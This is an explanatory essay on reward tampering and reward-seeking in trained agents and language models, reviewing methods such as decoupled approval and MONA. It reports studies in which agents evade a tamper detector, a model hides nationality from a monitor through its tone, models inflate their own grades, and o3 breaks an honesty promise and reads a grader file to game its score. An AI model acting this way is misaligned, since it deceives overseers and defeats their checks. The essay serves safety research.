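The robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, which lets the robot learn about each state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what they think of its standing in the shower.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts its readings. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 for room A while in A, and 1 for room B while in B. One of these readings may be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the robot can ask about both rooms from either one, and in both rooms it gets 0 for A and 1 for B. That answer could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupting it, so the robot can be certain that it is right.

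If at most *q* states corrupt feedback, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get feedback about each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. With three corrupt states, feedback from seven states is enough, because at least four of them must give accurate feedback. Designers might provide a safe state by bringing a robot back to the laboratory and having people carefully evaluate situations it has been in.

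An agent without such feedback can reduce its risk by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of seeking the highest. Most of these rewards will be genuine if high rewards are common and corruption is rare. Under the easy conditions described above, with at most 0.1 per cent of states corrupt, this limits the agent's long-run regret to about 0.06 per step.

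The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is and not on what it asks about. This is true of a broken sensor, but not of an owner who can't see under the rug. The owner will give the same wrong answer whichever room the robot is in, so a vote among seven rooms will also be wrong.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) adapts this idea to neural networks. An overseer gives each action a score, called approval, that reflects the action's long-term effects. Training favours the action with the highest approval at the current step, without counting later scores.

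The simplest safe arrangement would be for the agent to propose an action and wait for a score before acting. Even if it then tampered, the score for tampering would already be in. *Decoupled approval* aims for the same protection without the wait:

1. The policy draws an action to take. It separately draws a second action, called the query, using the same probabilities.
2. The agent takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
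3. The overseer scores the query, and any corruption alters that score on its way to the training algorithm.
4. The algorithm makes the query more or less likely, depending on the score. The action taken gets no credit for it.

Suppose the floor robot is equally likely to mop and to tamper with its scores. The overseer gives mopping 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to the next score. The table shows what the algorithm receives.

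| Action taken | Query is "mop" | Query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training scores the action the robot took, so it compares the 1 for mopping with the 10 for tampering and makes tampering more likely. Decoupled approval compares the average score for each action. Tampering raises both averages by 5 points, so mopping keeps its true lead of 1 point.

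For policy-gradient methods, the proof takes one line. Let δ be the overseer's score for the query *k*, let *c* be the corruption, and let π(*k*) be the probability of drawing *k*. The average update is

E[(δ + *c*) ∇ log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇ log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k*)].

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering. Separating *c* from the rest requires the corruption to be independent of the query, so the policy draws the two actions separately.

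### Where decoupling fails

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, a robot might convince its owner that tampering is good.

Suppose tampering now adds 10 points only when the query is also "tamper", and mopping always scores 1. If the robot tampers with probability *e*, a query about tampering scores 10*e* on average, which is more than mopping scores only if *e* is above 10 per cent. A robot that tampers less often than that would learn to stop, while one that tampers more often would learn to tamper even more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could extend to cases where self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but leave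 the proof to later work.

They also assume that the overseer's approval is accurate. Decoupling makes accurate approval harder, because the overseer has to predict the effects of an action that the agent may not take. It also doesn't protect against honest mistakes about those effects. If the owner thinks that pulling the rug over a puddle is a good way to dry the floor, the owner will give that action a high score whether or not the robot has just done it.

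### Tests in REALab

In most simulations, an agent can't tamper with its reward because the reward isn't part of the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation that stores each score as the distance between two blocks, measured along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block spoils the next score, and moving the other spoils every score from then on.

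Uesato and colleagues used a task in which the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. The agent can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score written to the blocks and the score read from them ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
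|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward stored outside the simulated world | 6% | 14.8 |

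The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate at which an agent moves them by accident. Policy gradient with decoupled approval matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Agents trained this way picked up blocks they passed while collecting apples but didn't go looking for blocks, because training gave no credit for getting into a position to tamper. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. How much decoupling helps in other tasks depends on how often the agent comes across chances to tamper while working.

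The detector caught every episode of tampering in recordings of an agent it hadn't been trained on. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty for being caught, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from secure rewards, so they were about as good as an overseer's scores could be. Each method had only two or three training runs. Most runs took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. The experiment tests whether decoupling prevents tampering with good feedback, but it does not show how to get good feedback.

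### MONA

Much of the benefit in REALab came from looking only one step ahead, and a later method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), relies on this entirely. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish reward hacks that take a single step from those that need several. At each step, the method trains the agent on that step's reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the action.

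An action whose only purpose is to set up a later trick earns no reward unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea for some other reason. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present state and rewards but no incentive to control later ones.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests.

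In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh applicant's small gap between income and expenses as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned of "very little disposable income" for an English applicant with identical finances. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its performance.

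The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent that plans far enough ahead first blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both boxes in, earning the reward twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some would have come from good strategies that the overseer couldn't foresee. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer would not have approved it. They propose MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, where developers can still detect and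 correct most reward hacking.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Discarding error messages is also a single action. If the overseer sees the command, MONA may help, because the overseer can judge the plan before knowing how it turns out. If the overseer sees only the log, the agent gains as much from hiding the error as it would without MONA.

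The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task that replaced the forecast with a result. After the model rewrote an application, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the outcome became the approval score. The hack came back, and the model learned to encode nationality in a tone that influenced the copy's decision. This is awkward for designers, since outcomes are often the best evidence that an overseer has made a mistake.

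*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that good forecasts are also hard to automate. Heath started from the data released with the original work, in which neural-network agents with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never hacked it, and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with two classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities.

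The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

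## Policies trained by a reward they do not see

Most of the agents discussed so far plan ahead. The floor robot that maximised its display, for example, worked out that covering the camera would guarantee a 0. Heath's agents in Camera Dropbox did what earlier training had made likely, without planning in this way. A neural network trained like this may have no plan to get reward and no idea that anyone is scoring it. Whether hiding the reward affects such a policy depends on how training uses the reward.

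### Where the reward goes

REINFORCE, the method that Africa and Ting used, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. The policy receives an observation *o*, gives each possible action a probability π(*a* | *o*), and draws one. The training program then takes the recorded score *R* and changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *o*).

The number α sets the step size, and *b* is a baseline, usually a running average of recent scores. The last factor is the direction of weight change that most increases the action's log probability. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

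*R* appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The policy's input is *o*, which need not contain any information about the score. The same is true of PPO and of GRPO, a related method for language models that compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the floor robot does one of two things each day. It either looks at the floor and mops if necessary, or covers the camera and rests. The logger records −0.4 on average in the first case and 0 in the second, and the robot never sees the log. Its policy has a single weight θ and covers the camera with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Averaged over both actions, the update is

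α × *p*(1 − *p*) × [0 − (−0.4)] = 0.4 α *p*(1 − *p*).

This is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so training makes the robot cover its camera more and more often. The true reward for covering the camera and resting averages −4, but the update does not use that number. Showing the robot its log would not change the calculation.

The process can be slow. With α = 0.1, a robot that follows the average update needs about 2,700 updates to go from covering its camera 1 per cent of the time to 50 per cent. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it needs about 25,300. If it starts at zero, it never learns to cover the camera. A reward-maximiser that understood its camera would cover it from the start, but the trained robot can learn to do so without understanding cameras.

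*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also shows that reinforcement learning depends on what a model already does. In its experiments, a key usually works, but when it fails, a model sometimes does better to switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models had first learned from, 9 of 10 runs in one setting learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83 per cent of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

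These experiments did not involve tampering, but the same limit should apply to it, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that a policy never tries. However, a policy can first tamper by accident. In REALab, agents with nothing to gain still disturbed the reward blocks in about 6 per cent of episodes, which is more than enough for a policy-gradient method to learn from.

### Dai's suggestion and Hubinger's test

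In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that people used "RL agent" to mean both an agent trained by reinforcement learning and an agent that maximises expected reward, such as AIXI. Dai suggested that a trained agent seems less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it has no direct access to the reward at each step.

This is a claim about goals, so the calculation above doesn't settle it. The floor robot might cover its camera out of trained habit, without aiming to affect the log. If the owner installed a second logger with its own camera, that robot would leave the new camera alone, while a robot that had learned to pursue the recorded score would look for the new camera.

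Dai was responding to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had proposed an experiment that would train an agent with its previous step's reward in its observations. A thought experiment from the same period shows why this might matter. It supposes that people had a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number of their descendants. People had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had trouble making them care about it directly. With the light, they might have come to want it to come on, and later found that they could take over the physical process that produced it. The light would also have helped them judge which plans were promising.

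Many systems produce a reward only when an episode ends, which is too late to show it to the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, received a single reward at the end of each game. Designers could get around this by joining several games into one episode, so that the agent sees the results of earlier games while it plays later ones.

The result of the test would probably also depend on how varied the training is. If the floor robot's scoring rule never changes, the robot can learn little from yesterday's score that would help it today, so nothing in training favors a habit of reading the score. If the owner changes the rule every week, a robot that reads its score can adapt within a day or two, while one that can't will keep making mistakes. Training would then reinforce a general habit of doing whatever raises the score, which is close to having reward as a goal.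 The same would apply to Cohen's imaginary agent, which learns unfamiliar video games in 50 attempts each.

A good test would therefore train matching policies, some that can see their reward and some that can't, on both narrow and varied tasks. It would then show some of them a false score, or give them a new way to alter the true one, and compare their behavior. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Several experiments come close, but each varies something else.

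### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Dai's suggestion assumes that a trained agent might well become a reward-maximiser if it could see its reward. Turner doubts this, arguing in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that deep reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents whose main goal is reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

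His example is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans at that moment, so the update strengthens whatever led it to pick up the trash and doesn't insert a thought about reward where there was none. Suppose the agent later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can foresee that this would make it press the button more often in future, but its training has made it care about trash, not updates. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it came to care about the button, it might stop picking up trash.

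Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

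Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, including any reward from tampering. But the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

I think the argument is right about what the update does, but the reply about selection holds only as long as reward and the task go together during training. Once the floor robot happens to cover its camera, the log no longer matches the state of the floor, and the update is computed from the log. Turner accepts this. He says that an agent that hits the reward button while exploring early in training will become more likely to hit it again, so people should keep the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do. That is good advice for a physical button, but it is harder to follow when the reward comes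 from a camera or a rater's opinion, because the agent affects these constantly just by working.

Turner also leaves the case of language models largely unresolved. He notes that pretraining changes the computations that reinforcement learning starts from, but he had not tried to analyse how. This could matter a great deal because, on his account, an agent becomes a reward optimiser most directly when it already makes some decisions with reward in mind and training strengthens them. Unlike a trash robot, a model trained on a large part of the internet may start with many thoughts about reward.

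### Byrnes on agents that plan

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, is much more worried than Turner. In *Reward Function Design*, he considers agents that learn a model of the world and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward a plan will lead to. Such an agent imagines plans, scores them with the value function and carries out the best. Its wants therefore depend on the value function, and the reward function affects them only through training, which moves the value function's estimates closer to each reward the agent receives.

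With enough training, the value function fits the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human feedback, for example, a plan to force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families will score highly. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting" and counts wireheading as a special case.

The planning part of this agent doesn't need to observe its reward either. The reward goes to the algorithm that trains the value function, just as *R* goes to the REINFORCE update. But the trained agent contains an estimate of its future reward and searches for plans that raise that estimate. It can therefore still try to maximise reward when the reward is hidden, so Dai's suggestion looks weaker for Byrnes's agents than for Turner's.

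Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent may never try wireheading. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their reward function would rate it highly, because their value function assigns a low value to addiction. Some go further and change what they will find rewarding, as when a person with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone. This is good from the person's point of view, but a designer may not want an agent that edits its own reward function to protect its present goals. If those goals are wrong, a correction that arrives only after the agent has carried out a plan may be too late.

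Designers could stop adjusting the value function before it fits the reward too closely. Byrnes thinks switching off this learning after a fixed time would be too crude. More selective ways of stopping might help, but they bring other problems, including goals that depend on the order of the agent's experiences.

He also uses a thought experiment to explore the effect of a hidden reward. Someone secretly puts a device in your brain and triggers a burst of reward whenever you look at wispy clouds. You would come to like looking at them. If you then learned about the device, you probably wouldn't lose this taste at once, or develop an overriding urge to seize the controls. He contrasts this with a smoker who hears for the first time that e-cigarettes satisfy the same craving and are cheaper and healthier. The smoker will want to try one. The first example suggests that a hidden reward makes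 an agent like whatever it could see when the reward arrived. The second suggests that learning where the reward comes from can change what the agent pursues.

Byrnes also gives an example of bad-news avoidance. The genome can build in a penalty for seeing a large spider, but it has no direct way to detect a spider that you know is behind the sofa. A learner with only this penalty finds that closing its eyes stops it. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this problem because the reward also responds to thoughts that resemble the sight of a spider, so a person who shuts their eyes still feels bad. Designers who base the floor robot's reward on its beliefs about the floor use much the same remedy.

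### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's experiment is the closest match to the REINFORCE calculation. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in a sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and an external measure of accuracy set its reward.
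- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-graded condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-graded condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus accuracy. For summaries, inflation peaked at about 0.92 under self-grading, compared with about 0.55 in the honest condition. The models were therefore very overconfident even without control of the reward, and that control added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, inflation under self-grading was about 0.20. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic.

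The models' input probably never included their reward. Africa and Ting write that the model "receives a scalar reward" each round, but the steps they describe use it only to calculate the update. Under self-grading, the model writes the number that becomes its reward. But it also writes a grade in the honest condition, in response to the same prompt, so the prompt did not indicate whether the grade would become the reward.

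The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can reinforce tampering with a reward the policy doesn't receive as input. It can't show whether seeing the reward would have made the tampering worse, because the policy's access to the reward was the same in the honest and self-graded conditions.

It also says little about goals. With a self-assigned grade *g*, the update for a round is

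α (*g* − *b*) × [∇ log π(answer) + ∇ log π(grade)].

Rewarding a high grade makes the model more likely to give high grades and to repeat the answer that came before, however bad that answer was. Once the model gives itself nearly full marks every time, the baseline *b* rises to about the same level as the grade *g*, so *g* − *b* is close to zero and training almost stops. This is enough to explain how a useless summary can get a high reward, without assuming that the model wanted reward.

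Mistral kept 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this to mean that a capable model may treat honest work and tampering as additive sources of reward. But a correct answer earned nothing extra unless the model graded it higher. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and training didn't erase the skill.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a less formal project, comes closer to varying what a model knows about its reward. Zhong had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as that answer's reward. Training encouraged answers that the model would rate highly, but it didn't directly encourage high ratings, because the rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model in the prompt that it was in training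 and could use the rating to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked for a rating.

The runs had very different results. In one, the model learned to include praise for its own work in its answer, announcing "a full Band 10/10". The praise misled the judge, which was the model itself. The two prompts told the model different things about how its rating would be used, but it could see the rating in both cases because it wrote the number itself. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

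### An easy reset

Metoyer's agents solved their task in 2 of 80 runs when they could reset their simulated needs, and in 71 of 80 when they couldn't. A short calculation shows that the agents would have earned more reward by solving the task.

The agent has three needs, each starting at 0.5. The sum of their squares, called the "drive", starts at 0.75. At each step, the satisfaction part of the reward is the fall in the drive, *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁. Over an episode these falls add up to *D*₀ − *D*_T, where *T* is the last step. The drive can't go below zero, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 in satisfaction, however often it resets its needs. Reaching the goal by the typical shortest route, which took 17 steps, earns about 0.98 more.

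The best plan is to reset the needs once or twice and still go to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found such a plan for each, with a discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, so they weren't consistent wireheaders either. The entropy of their choices, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is 1.95. An agent acting at random would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew back slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew back faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO fails to learn the task and the policy stays diffuse.

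Part of the reason may be that the reset removed useful hints. Without the reset, picking up the key and opening the door relieve needs, so the agent earns some reward before it reaches the goal. An agent whose needs are always near zero earns almost nothing for these steps. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting, agents trained on the task reward alone, with no hints, solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with hints and a reset solved it in 1 of 20.

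In that setting, a tampering penalty of 0.01 points per press raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 points raised it to all 20. The collapse also occurred in a second task, where agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

Metoyer varied whether the agent could tamper and what it lost by tampering, but not what it could see. In every version, the policy saw the levels of its needs, and the satisfaction part of its reward can be calculated from these with simple arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from the results whether hiding the levels would have helped.

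The results do support Turner on one point, that a policy trained on a reward may be very bad at maximising it. A planning reward-maximiser that knew the layout would have pressed the reset and then opened the door. In some runs without a reset, agents got stuck repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up. On the layouts Metoyer checked, agents from the setting where needs grew fastest lost an average of 0.94 points this way.

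### Models that think about their grader

Reinforcement learning had already led language models to tamper more deliberately. According to Metoyer's review of earlier work, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on tasks they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. The study examined how one kind of cheating leads to another, and it predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning in recent models.

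*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on goals. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The degree can vary between kinds of task. This condition is weaker than being a reward-maximiser because it includes a model that pursues a high score only as a means to something else.

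Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward but behaving as intended. The boat that circled in *CoastRunners* was hacking its reward without any concept of reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader behaves identically to one that wants to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks. A model that cares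 only about its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

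| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to adopt trivial habits, such as using double quotation marks, if it believed the grader liked them. Its sensitivity changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the later model had probably not just become better at following the documents in general.

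In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-120b. On average, the original model shifted 33 points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

One weakness of the method is that a model may recognise the situation as a test and act accordingly, as some did. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The effect may also not be general. It did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference could come from the models, how much reinforcement learning they had, or the details of the two studies.

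Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed about the grader, but did not compare models that saw their scores in training with models that didn't. Their results still count against a strong reading of Dai's suggestion. If OpenAI trained o3 in the usual way, using the score only to update its weights, then hiding the score from the model was not enough to prevent reward-seeking.

A language model may be able to work out how it will be scored even if it never sees its reward, because it knows a good deal about how people train and test language models and often finds clues in the task itself. In one of the paper's examples, a version of o3 found a file called grader.py in its working directory and added irrelevant code to its answer because the file checked for it. The model didn't need to see its score because it could read how the score would be calculated. The floor robot would be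 in a similar position if it had the logger's code but not the log.

### Why reward-seeking may spread

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait can spread through training. In its basic form, the change in a trait's frequency depends on the covariance between the trait and reward, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to score above average. The floor robot's update has this form, with 0.4 *p*(1 − *p*) as the covariance between covering the camera and the recorded score.

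Suppose a tenth of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.5. If training scaled each answer's frequency in proportion to its score, the share with such reasoning would rise to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8 per cent. This would happen whatever the reason for the higher scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this with a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. A trait that accompanied high quality still spread, one that accompanied poor quality died out, and one that no action displayed could not change.

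In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research extended this approach in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

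Training on more varied tasks can favor reward-seeking reasoning over habits that help with only one task. If a model trains on 100,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 tasks, a habit that helps with only one task can help in 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 tasks, it can help in only 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000 episodes either way. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning win out even if it is very rare at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in how rare the reasoning was initially.

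Turner raised this possibility in 2022, noting that many different tasks might all reinforce thinking about reward. He added that the same training also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. This is plausible, because trying to do what the user asked also works across many tasks. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would end up seeking reward instead of following instructions.

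Errors in grading could favour reward-seeking over following the user. Suppose the grader and the user agree on 95 per cent of tasks, where both strategies score 1. On the other 5 per cent, reward-seeking scores 1 and following the user scores 0, so reward-seeking averages 1 and following the user averages 0.95. If the two strategies start out equally common and each grows in proportion to its average score, the odds in favour of reward-seeking reach 13 to 1 after 50 rounds.

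None of this work varies whether the policy sees its reward, but it suggests two effects to measure. Seeing the score could make a model think about reward more often, and it could make such thinking more effective at raising the score, because the model could correct wrong guesses about its grader. If Dai is right, hiding the score should reduce at least one of these effects. The size of the reduction would depend on what else the model can find out about its grader, and o3 could evidently find out quite a lot.
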